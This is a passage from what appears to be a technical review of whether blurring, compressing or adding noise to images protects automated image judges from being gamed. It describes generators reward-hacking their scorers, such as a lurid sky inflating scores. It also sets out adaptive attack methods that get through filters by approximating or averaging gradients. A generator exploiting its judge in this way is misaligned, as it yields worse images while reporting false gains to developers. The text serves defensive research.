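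Unoptimised random noise can also reveal which frequencies a model is sensitive to. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two InternVL3 models detect best, and found that noise at those frequencies reduced their accuracy most. If this holds more widely, a developer could test which frequencies a judge is most sensitive to before choosing a filter, instead of assuming that the finest detail is the most dangerous.

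The experiment closest to an automated judge is in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), which asked vision-language models to score how real an image looked, from 0 to 10. At each step, the researchers made several slightly different high-frequency changes to the image, had the model score each version, and kept the one that moved the score furthest in the desired direction. Changes that people could not see made generated images pass as real and real ones pass as generated. Middle-frequency changes found by a similar search made the models' captions shorter and less informative.

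A filter might well stop the high-frequency version of the exploit. But image generators often leave traces in fine detail that can help a judge assess realism, and a blur would hide those too. Vice and colleagues did not test whether coarse changes could have raised the realism score instead.

### Whether coarse exploits cost the attacker more

A defender can accept that coarse exploits exist and still argue for forcing attackers to use them, because coarse changes may have to be larger and people may notice them. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that a network relying on low frequencies might resist imperceptible changes without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

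Estimates of how much larger a change must be when it is limited to low frequencies vary widely. The factor was about eight for CLIP, but Guo and colleagues' 14-cycle attack needed a typical change only about 1.6 times as large as the unrestricted one. They describe all the changes in that experiment as imperceptible, and Maiya and colleagues also report imperceptible low-frequency changes on the larger datasets. The disagreement with Sharma and colleagues is probably due in part to the size of the changes tested. Maiya and colleagues generally allowed 4 levels on ImageNet, while the changes that were visible in the earlier work used 16.

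Even if fooling a judge takes much more visible changes to an image, that protects the judge only if something limits how visible the changes can be. An attacker trying to get a photograph past a content filter has to keep it looking normal to the people who will see it. A generator in training doesn't have this constraint, because in a run like Ban and colleagues' nobody looks at every image. If a lurid sky raises the score, training will reinforce it, however obvious it would be to a person.

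An unsupervised judge can still benefit from degraded inputs if another automatic check penalises large changes. In image editing, for example, a developer can measure how much the result differs from the source outside the area the user wanted to change. A penalty for departing from the original generator may also help, but it depends on how unusual an image is for that generator, not on how visible the change is, so a dramatic sunset might incur a very small penalty.

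Forcing exploits into coarse content makes them easier to discover through occasional inspection between training runs, even if nobody supervises the judge during a run. If half of a generator's pictures have the same lurid sky, a random sample of ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times. If the exploit were an invisible pattern, a person wouldn't see it however many pictures they inspected.

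Coarse exploits are easier to detect than invisible ones, but they may be worse for users. An invisible pattern inflates the score and may stop the generator from improving, but it leaves the picture looking the same, whereas a coarse exploit changes what people see. If a filter leads the generator to replace the invisible pattern with a lurid sky, and nobody inspects the results before release, users will get worse pictures.

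## Whether degraded images make a network judge by shape

A generator can exploit a judge through coarse features as well as fine ones, but blur might still help if it changed which features the judge used. Many researchers believe image networks recognise things mainly by texture, such as fur or brickwork, while people go by shape. If so, blurring away the texture might make a judge rely on shape, which could bring its scores closer to people's and make them harder to game. But researchers dispute whether networks prefer texture, and whether relying on shape makes a network harder to fool.

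### A cat with an elephant's skin

The belief comes largely from a test by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these cue-conflict images into 16 everyday classes. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

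shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither class don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and the widely used ResNet-50 had 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a stylised copy of ImageNet, in which each photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. So the preference for texture comes at least partly from the training images and isn't fixed by the network's design. The new network was 60.2% accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the network trained on them. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones eliminated this loss of accuracy.

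### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the cue-conflict images favour texture. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, so the image contains more evidence for the elephant than for the cat. It also carries over colours and small shapes, so an "elephant" answer may not be due to texture alone. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape.

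Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to break up large shapes, and used a 6 by 6 grid to break up small ones. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and networks kept.

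| | Large shapes broken up | Small shapes broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

They conclude that these networks rely mostly on small shapes rather than texture. This conclusion depends heavily on the second column, because the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more from smoothed texture than from broken-up large shapes. Cutting a picture into 36 pieces also interrupts any texture pattern wider than a piece and adds false edges.

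The strength of each alteration also affects the result. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) smoothed images much more heavily than Burgert and colleagues did, and separately jumbled them into 32 irregular pieces. Their ResNet-101 classified 85% of the jumbled images correctly but only 33% of the smoothed ones. Burgert and colleagues found the reverse pattern with their basic ResNet-50. Different training may account for some of the gap, but generalising from one filter setting is risky.

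The cue-conflict and suppression tests can also disagree without either being wrong, because the first measures which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict, and the second measures whether it can still recognise an object without one of them. Suppose a network gives a class 4 points for the right texture and 3 for the right shape, and needs only 2 points to recognise it. It will classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias is zero. But it will still recognise an ordinary cat when either cue is removed, so a suppression test will show no dependence on texture.

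The suppression test better predicts how well a judge will score smoothed images. The cue-conflict test more closely resembles gaming, because a generator can add a misleading cue while leaving the accurate ones in place.

### Blurring the input of a finished judge

Blurring the input of a trained judge is different from training a judge on blurred images. Blurring the input removes information but leaves the network's weights unchanged. If the network learned to associate broad patches of grey with elephants, it will still do so when the image is blurred. Training on blurred images changes the weights, and the judge can then be given sharp images.

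None of the experiments described here measured a trained network's shape bias when its inputs were blurred. Blur might increase that bias by removing the finest wrinkles of the elephant skin, but it would leave the larger folds and the colour, and it would also soften the cat's outline. When Burgert and colleagues compared filters, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels preserved the pattern of edges much less well than the bilateral filter, scoring 0.58 against 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no change. The bilateral filter is therefore a better tool than Gaussian blur for removing texture while keeping shape.

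A network that uses shape may not cope well with blur either. Geirhos and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was more robust than the ordinary one to almost every distortion they tried, but not to blur. They suggest that it may have learned to rely on sharp edges. If so, blurring its inputs would remove the feature it uses to find shapes.

A trained network can adapt to blur with fairly little retraining. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used blurred images to tune only the scaling and offset values in a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals within a steady range. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The main filters stayed the same, so the network had already learned features that survive blur but had given them little weight.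 A developer who wants a judge to work from blurred images should probably make this kind of adjustment, but the gain was measured on images that nobody had altered to fool the network, so it doesn't show that the judge would be harder to game.

### A training schedule copied from infancy

The most ambitious attempt to create shape bias through degraded training images is the developmental visual diet of Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Babies see blurry, low-contrast, washed-out images, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match, so that a network "grows up" as it trains. In their main version, each pass through the training images represents two months of life. Three things change with age:

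- **Acuity.** A Gaussian blur fades as the simulated child gets older. Vision of 20/600, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 600, corresponds to σ of about 9 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. Normal adult vision corresponds to about 0.3 pixels.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** The program splits the image into waves and deletes those below a threshold, which depends on the image's strongest wave and falls with age.
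- **Colour.** Images start out grey and gradually gain full colour.

Unlike blur, the contrast step keeps fine edges if they are strong and deletes coarse shading if it is weak. It still removes a lot of fine detail, much as JPEG compression does, because fine waves in photographs are mostly weak.

Lu and colleagues tested every network on sharp images. With ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The main version of the diet raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. A faster schedule, which spent less time on degraded images, raised shape bias to 70% and gave slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training. A slower schedule raised shape bias to 90%.

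They also trained networks with only some of the changes. Blur alone raised shape bias to 41%, and blur with the colour change raised it to 44%. The contrast change alone raised it to 73%, compared with 85% for all three together. These results give little reason to expect that blur alone will teach a judge to use shape. When they shuffled the ages instead of presenting them in order, shape bias was lower for most of training.

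The networks trained on the full diet were also more accurate on damaged images. At high levels of damage, they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on images with noise, blur or simulated bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pixelated, compressed or otherwise low-quality images. Again, most of the benefit came from the contrast change. Blur and colour training helped mainly with JPEG compression and other kinds of blur.

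The gains against adversarial attacks are harder to interpret. Under the strongest version of one standard attack, accuracy was 39% with the diet and 11% without it. But the attack could change each colour value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness level and roughly a sixteenth of what Maiya and colleagues generally allowed on ImageNet. The study's "black-box attacks" were random noise rather than changes optimised to fool the network. So the diet appears to help against extremely small attacks, but this is weak evidence about an optimiser that can change the picture freely.

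### Whether using shape makes a network robust

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness of their stylised network to its use of shape. Mummadi and colleagues suspected that it came from the variety of painting styles instead. To test this, they trained networks on edge drawings, which keep shapes but have no variety of style and almost no texture, and compared them with networks trained on stylised photographs and on several mixtures. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs.

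The table shows answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from them, and average accuracy on photographs across 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
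| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings more than tripled shape bias, but accuracy on damaged photographs fell slightly. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varied styles applied to fairly natural images, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

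This is good evidence that shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust. It doesn't rule out that shape helps, because edge drawings look so unlike photographs that training on them may have done harm in other ways. The experiment also tested ordinary image damage, not adversarial attacks, and used only 20 classes, though Mummadi and colleagues report similar findings with 200.

The same doubt applies to the developmental diet. Lu and colleagues present robustness as a consequence of shape-based vision, but their schedule, which also exposes the network to many kinds of altered images, could have increased shape bias and robustness separately.

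Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to one narrow band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how much noise 14 people and 76 networks could tolerate before they stopped recognising objects. People were most sensitive to noise in a one-octave band, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Networks were sensitive over a band two to four times as wide.

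The human band lies well above the 16 cycles that a 32 by 32 image can hold. People can recognise most scenes at that size, but they apparently rely heavily on finer detail when it is available. A blur strong enough to leave only the gist would therefore remove the frequencies that people depend on most to recognise objects.

Subramanian and colleagues found that the width, position and sensitivity of a network's spatial-frequency band accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias and, among adversarially trained networks, 66% of the variation in robustness. Adversarial training made networks harder to attack, but it also made their bands even wider and so less like the human band. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrower bands might make networks more robust.

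In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) began with networks trained to match recorded human brain activity, a kind of training that makes them more robust to attack. Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on the human band (a rank correlation of 0.98) and with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87).

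They then trained new networks to favour one band or the other. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all the waves outside the chosen band. The images kept their usual amount of detail, but only the detail in the chosen band still carried useful information. The networks shifted towards the intended frequencies. Those trained to favour the human band, or both bands together, were easier to attack than ordinary networks. Favouring low frequencies made networks at most modestly harder to attack, even though it shifted their reliance much further than brain-guided training had.

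Shao and colleagues also tried ordinary filtering, including low-pass filters, and found no gain in adversarial robustness. This is the closest test here of whether training on blurred images helps a network resist attack. Scrambling may work slightly better because the network still encounters fine detail and learns to ignore it. A network trained on blurred images has less opportunity to learn to ignore misleading detail, which could be a problem when it later receives a sharp image.

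Another option is to train a network to respond the same way to an image and its blurred copy. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, did this on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on damaged images rose by only 0.3 percentage points, with gains on blurred images and losses on noisy ones. They hoped the training would encourage shape bias but did not measure it.

### Vision-language models

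Many current judges are vision-language models, so results from older classifiers may not apply to them. Heinert and colleagues compared 43 classifiers, including 12 vision-language models. On the cue-conflict test, CLIP had a shape bias of 56% with a vision transformer but 25% with a convolutional network. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet had 18%. Heinert and colleagues also cite Gavrikov and colleagues, who found that vision-language models seem to be more shape-biased than the image networks inside them.

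Shape bias predicted how well the 43 classifiers coped with damaged images, with a rank correlation of 0.79. A second measure predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.95. It averages a network's accuracy on images with little texture and on images with little shape, relative to its accuracy on the originals. This suggests that being able to cope when either cue is reduced is more useful than preferring shape. ConvNeXt L, a large convolutional network, had a shape bias of only 35% but kept 78% of its accuracy on damaged images, compared with 70% for the more shape-biased CLIP model. But the second measure may partly reflect how good a network is overall, since strong networks tend to do well on every kind of altered image.

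Lu and colleagues tested three larger vision-language models on pictures of scenes arranged to form a hidden shape, such as a city whose buildings together look like a cat. GPT-4o named the shape in 15% of pictures, Llama 4 Scout in 12% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%. A ResNet-50 trained on the slowest version of the developmental diet named it in 36%. All three larger models are now well out of date. The prompt also called for only the best of 1,000 class labels, so a model may have detected the shape but reasonably named the scene instead.

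In the same test, a network trained on stylised images named the hidden shape only 14% of the time, despite its strong shape bias on cue-conflict images. Following a cat's outline when it conflicts with elephant-skin texture evidently takes a different skill from assembling a cat from distant parts of a scene. A judge meant to assess composition needs the second skill more.

A network can depend on much the same cues as people and still be easy to exploit. In the experiments by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was the network closest to people for every cue except colour, where it came a close second. But Nie and colleagues could fool it almost every time with tiny changes, and the FLUX.2 generator gamed PickScore, which builds on CLIP.

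### What a shape-based judge would reward

Changing a judge's training is a much better supported way to make it use shape than blurring its input. Training on stylised images and training on the developmental diet both greatly increased shape bias, and the resulting networks could work with sharp images. But these networks were classifiers, and a preference scorer would still need to learn from human votes afterwards. Those votes depend on fine detail as well as shape, so the scorer might lose some of its shape bias.

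Relying on shape can also make a judge worse at telling similar things apart. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with a shape-biased one whose filters covered a wider area, retraining only the final layer of each for every task. The shape-biased network was slightly more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). For a preference judge, choosing among twenty similar pictures of a harbour is more like telling dog breeds apart than recognising sketches.

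The cue-conflict test also treats the shape answer as the human one, which makes sense when people are naming an object but less sense when they are choosing which picture they prefer. Someone who asks for a picture of a cat will probably be unhappy with one that has elephant skin, even though they would still call it a cat. A judge that relied only on shape would give that picture a perfect score.

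## Whether the protection survives an optimiser that knows the filter

Degrading the input to an already trained judge may do little to change which cues the judge relies on. It could still make exploits harder to find, and a filter often stops tricks designed for the unfiltered judge, r(x). A policy trained on filtered scores is a tougher test, because training favours whatever raises the filtered score, r(T(x)).

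### How an optimiser searches through a filter

Attacks on neural networks usually use the gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise if each colour value in an image increased slightly. The attacker changes each value a little in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Against a filtered judge, the attacker needs the gradient of r(T(x)), and how to get it depends on the filter.

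A blur is the easiest case, because its output changes smoothly with its input. If B is the blur written as a matrix, so that T(x) = Bx, the chain rule gives

gradient of r(Bx) = Bᵀ × (gradient of r at the blurred image)

A Gaussian blur B equals its transpose Bᵀ, apart from effects at the image's border. The optimiser therefore gets the gradient for the original image by blurring the judge's gradient for the blurred image. This removes fine patterns from the gradient and leaves coarse ones, so the attack produces coarse changes even if the attacker never considers spatial frequency.

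The finer a pattern is, the stronger it also has to be to survive the blur. With σ at 4 pixels, a wave 21 pixels long has to be twice as strong to have the same effect as it would without the blur. A wave 8 pixels long would have to be more than a hundred times as strong, which rules out most patterns that fine.

Compression and colour reduction round values, which breaks the gradient calculation. If a filter rounds brightness to the nearest multiple of 32, most small changes, such as raising a pixel from 100 to 101, don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) run the image through the real filter to get the score, but calculate the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This approximation makes each step slightly wrong, but the filtered image is close enough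 to the original for the attack to succeed over many steps.

A random filter produces a different gradient at every call. The solution is to average over several random versions, because

gradient of E[r(T(x))] = E[gradient of r(T(x))]

Against a defence that randomly switched off parts of a network, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave a useful gradient.

An attacker who has only the scores can try many small changes and keep those that help. This takes more queries, but it works whether or not the filter is smooth.

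Training a generator on filtered scores optimises it against the filter and the scorer together, in the same ways. Ban and colleagues' method needed only the scores, so it would have worked unchanged if they had compressed every image before scoring it. Other methods pass gradients from the scorer back to the generator. To use these methods with a rounding filter in front of the scorer, a developer has to approximate the filter's gradient, and so builds the attack that Athalye and colleagues describe.

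Training isn't exactly like an attack, because an attacker can set the pixels of one image freely, while a policy can make only the changes its generator can learn.

### What happened to filtered classifiers

Feature squeezing, a defence proposed by Xu, Evans and Qi, simplifies the image. In early tests it prevented between 84% and 100% of adversarial examples, but those examples had been designed without the filter. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues designed new ones with the filter in place. They attacked MNIST handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs, and recorded the average L2 size of the changes that succeeded.

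| Filter | Change needed, MNIST | Change needed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 1.29 | not reported |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 pixels | 0.612 | not reported |
| Eight levels per colour | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| Black and white only | 3.86 | not reported |

The attack succeeded on all the images with every filter in the table. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which smooths away specks and fine lines. The 3 by 3 version, which had given Xu and his co-authors their best accuracy on digits, made the classifier slightly easier to fool than no filter did. The 5 by 5 version more than halved the change needed to fool the classifier, perhaps because it erased parts of the pen strokes and left less information to classify.

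Reducing the number of colours nearly tripled the change needed to fool the classifier on digits and more than quadrupled it on photographs, although He and colleagues describe even the larger changes to photographs as imperceptible. Their attack on this filter was fairly crude. It only checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier, so a better attack might need a smaller change. The result doesn't support blur in particular, because rounding can erase a faint pattern whether it is coarse or fine.

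Athalye and colleagues used large photographs from ImageNet to test early defences that cropped or compressed a photograph, reduced its colours, or rebuilt it from clean patches. The strongest defence had kept accuracy above 60%. Attacks that took the filter into account reduced accuracy to 0% and let the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gave.

Randomness alone did not protect the classifier either. One defence enlarged each photograph by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. Its inventors' own strongest attack reduced accuracy only to 32.8%, and they dismissed averaging over many more random versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues did that averaging and reduced accuracy to 0% without changing any colour value by more than 8 brightness levels. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times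 out of ten, so their result did not depend on a lucky random draw.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for averaging over noise, which covers practically no changes with an L2 size above about 1.2 when the noise has σ = 0.25. A change of 8 levels at every value of a 299 by 299 photograph has an L2 size of about 16.

Adversarial training held up much better than filtering. In the same tests, an adversarially trained network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 8 levels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared 16 models at each of several image sizes. Adversarial training produced the most robust model in all cases but one, where a classifier built on CLIP, with JPEG compression in front of it, did best.

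### A defence built from several resolutions

A more elaborate defence gave a network several degraded copies of an image at once. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) shrank each 32 by 32 pixel photograph to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged the copies back to the original size, and stacked them with the full-resolution version. They added noise, small random shifts, and changes of contrast and colour to every copy, and compared the shifts to the eye's tiny involuntary movements.

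The network then made a separate prediction from each of many internal layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, many of its earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog. Their rule for combining the predictions, CrossMax, limits the influence of any layer whose prediction is unusually confident.

Without adversarial training, they reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing changes of up to 8 levels. The CIFAR-100 result beat the best existing defence by about 5 percentage points.

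Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, suspected that AutoAttack was missing adversarial examples. To check, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. They also plotted how the network's output varied around an image and found sharp spikes in all directions, which made the gradient almost useless. The spikes came largely from the randomness and shrank when the researchers averaged over many draws.

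Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found changes that fooled this simpler network, and then refined them against the full defence. They repeated the refinement from several starting points and averaged gradients over the random alterations. In the first version of their work, this attack reduced accuracy to almost zero.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced an error in that version to the repeated rounds. Each round limited the change to 8 levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. After 20 rounds, a pixel could have moved by 160 levels, enough to obscure the image. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake". The table includes Zhang and colleagues' corrected results.

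| | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attack with the error | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

Fort argues that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. His own adaptive attack on a larger version of the network left accuracy on CIFAR-100 above 20%, a figure he calls preliminary. This is compatible with the corrected 14%, which is for a smaller network trained with the public code. The defence does provide some protection, since an ordinary network's accuracy would fall to about zero under changes of this size. But the adaptive attacks on both sides lowered accuracy far more than AutoAttack did, and the corrected CIFAR-10 figure is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training. The results also can't show how much of the remaining protection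 comes from the low-resolution copies, because the defence also uses noise, random shifts and many internal layers.

Fort also objects that some images that fool the network fool people too. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the network, with a short list of possible labels. Like the network, most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. If a change makes people see a road, it seems unfair to count the answer "road" as a failure. Similarly, a change that makes people like a picture more isn't gaming a preference judge. However, two chosen examples can't establish how many successful attacks also change what people see, and Fort says only that they are not infrequent.

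When an optimiser started from a blank image and maximised the network's score for "cat", the result had features of a cat, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that the network was still easy to fool. A judge could be a good guide for painting a harbour from nothing and still give undeserved points for small changes to the finished picture. The recognisable pictures that Liu and colleagues and others obtained from averaged CLIP scores therefore don't show that the averaged score resists small attacks.

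### A benchmark of filtered image-quality scorers

Unlike classifiers, which choose labels, judges give scores. The closest large test of filters on judges used image-quality scorers, which rate how good a photograph looks without comparing it to an original. People already game quality measures. For example, the widely used video compression program libaom has an option that sharpens the picture to raise its score on a measure called VMAF.

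Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, tested 25 defences on seven scorers. They used 1,000 photographs that people had rated for quality, with smaller sets for the slower tests. They ran 14 attacks meant to raise each scorer's output, nine using gradients and five using only the scores. In the uninformed test, they attacked the scorer alone and applied the filter afterwards. In the adaptive test, they attacked the scorer and filter together.

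They measured how well the scores agree with human ratings by Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the photographs by human rating and again by score, and takes the difference d between each photograph's two positions. With n photographs and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship. If a scorer ranks five photographs as people do, except that it swaps first with second and fourth with fifth, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

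The other main measure is the score shift. For an original photograph x and its attacked version x′, this is the average of

|r(T(x′)) − r(x)| / (range of r) × 100%

A shift of 60% means that the score of the attacked and filtered photograph differs from the original's, on average, by 60% of the scorer's full range. The table shows averages over scorers and attacks for some of the filters.

| Filter | Correlation, no attack | Correlation, uninformed attack | Correlation, adaptive attack | Score shift, uninformed | Score shift, adaptive |
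|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | – | 60% | – |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 18% | 49% |
| Median filter | 0.637 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 17% | 59% |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 14% | 81% |
| Mirroring | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 | 10% | 88% |
| Random cropping | 0.706 | 0.575 | 0.441 | 16% | 22% |
| Random rotation | 0.667 | 0.582 | 0.502 | 11% | 19% |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.567 | 17% | 56% |
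| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 | 12% | 32% |

Differentiable JPEG replaces the hard rounding in JPEG compression with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. The first row has no adaptive results because it has no filter to adapt to.

### Why blur reduced the score shift but not the damage

Gaussian blur reduced the score shift caused by the uninformed attack from 60% to 18%. But the blurred scorers' rankings of the attacked photographs matched people's rankings less closely than the unprotected scorers' did, with a correlation of 0.347 compared with 0.453. Gushchin and colleagues tried up to five blur settings and reported the one with the highest correlation under this attack.

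This is partly because blur had already reduced the correlation to 0.569 on unattacked photographs. Quality scorers are supposed to measure sharpness, among other things, and blurring all the photographs makes them harder to tell apart.

The small score shift may also come from two errors that cancel out. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of 16 filters against attacks made without knowledge of the filter. It measured how far scores from a scorer called Linearity were from their original values after filtering. Blur moved the scores of unattacked photographs by 24% on average. On photographs attacked with a common family of gradient methods, the score after blurring was only 11% from the original. The attack had raised the score, and the blur had probably lowered it again because the scorer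 penalises blurry photographs. A filter that lowers every score will look protective on this measure, whether or not it removes the attack.

So blur can make a judge harder to game in the sense that undeserved increases get smaller, while making its rankings worse.

### Why mirroring is a useful comparison

Mirroring a photograph removes no detail and involves no randomness, but it was one of the best defences against uninformed attacks. With mirroring, the correlation was 0.710, close to the value for unattacked photographs. The attacks evidently depended on exact positions in the image, so any filter that moved things around would have disrupted them. A filter's success against uninformed attacks is therefore poor evidence that those attacks relied on fine detail.

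Mirroring should give no protection against an adaptive attack, because the attacker can mirror the photograph, attack the bare scorer, and mirror the result back. The correlation fell to 0.356, below the 0.453 for unprotected scorers. The two situations should be almost equivalent, so the difference suggests that the adaptive and uninformed figures aren't perfectly comparable, and that a gap of about 0.1 between them may mean little.

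Mirroring is therefore probably the better baseline for the other adaptive results. Blur's correlation of 0.278 is no better than mirroring's 0.356, though its score shift was much smaller, at 49% against 88%. Blur seems to limit how far an adaptive attack can move the score, but the judge doesn't rank the attacked photographs any better.

The benchmark's public leaderboard, from Lomonosov Moscow State University (MSU, 2024), is little help in choosing a filter for training because it ranks filters only against attacks that don't account for the filter. A developer relying on it could mistake mirroring for a serious defence. Its latest dated update is from June 2024.

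### Noise and JPEG did better

Random noise kept a correlation of 0.567 under adaptive attack, twice that of blur. Cropping and rotation also beat blur, and the score moved by only about a fifth of its range. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that filters with a random element are harder to adapt to and that simply removing high frequencies doesn't work well, which fits the view that randomness protects a judge better than removing detail does.

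Differentiable JPEG did best among the simple filters, at 0.651. Gushchin and colleagues list it among the methods that involve randomness, but JPEG compression itself is not random. It may have done well because it keeps strong detail and rounds away weak detail, so the scorer could still measure sharpness. Its correlation on unattacked photographs was 0.729, almost as high as without a filter.

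The attacks may also have been too weak. Rounding and randomness made earlier defences look better than they were, and Athalye and colleagues reduced JPEG-protected classifiers to 0% accuracy. An attack that follows the gradient from a single draw of noise, or a poor approximation to the gradient of JPEG, will miss exploits that a more careful attack would find. A policy that trains for thousands of steps has many chances to find them.

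With noise, the score shift under adaptive attack was 56%, almost as large as for an unprotected scorer. The correlation stayed fairly high because every photograph was attacked, and a trick that raises all scores by a similar amount leaves their order intact. During training, however, images with the trick compete against images without it. An increase of half the scorer's range would easily outweigh a real improvement, so the policy would learn the trick.

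The results behind all these averages vary widely between scorers and attacks, so a developer can't assume that a filter's average result will hold for a particular judge. For adaptive correlation, the reported range is ±0.18 for blur, ±0.17 for noise and resizing, and ±0.11 for differentiable JPEG. The gap between JPEG and blur is larger than their ranges combined, but the ranges for noise and blur overlap. The score shift of an unprotected scorer averages 60 percentage points, with a range of ±57.

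### Smoothing the scorers

Gushchin and colleagues also tested six defences based on randomised smoothing. Four of them divide a scorer's range into ten grades, grade many noisy copies of a photograph, and take the most common grade. The other two take the median of the noisy copies' scores, which works even for a scorer without a fixed range. Some versions pass each noisy copy through a denoising network before scoring it.

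With plain noise and grades, the correlation was 0.63 without an attack and 0.59 with one. When a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removed the noise before grading, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.76. Median smoothing gave 0.67 and 0.64, and adding a denoiser raised these to 0.79 and 0.75.

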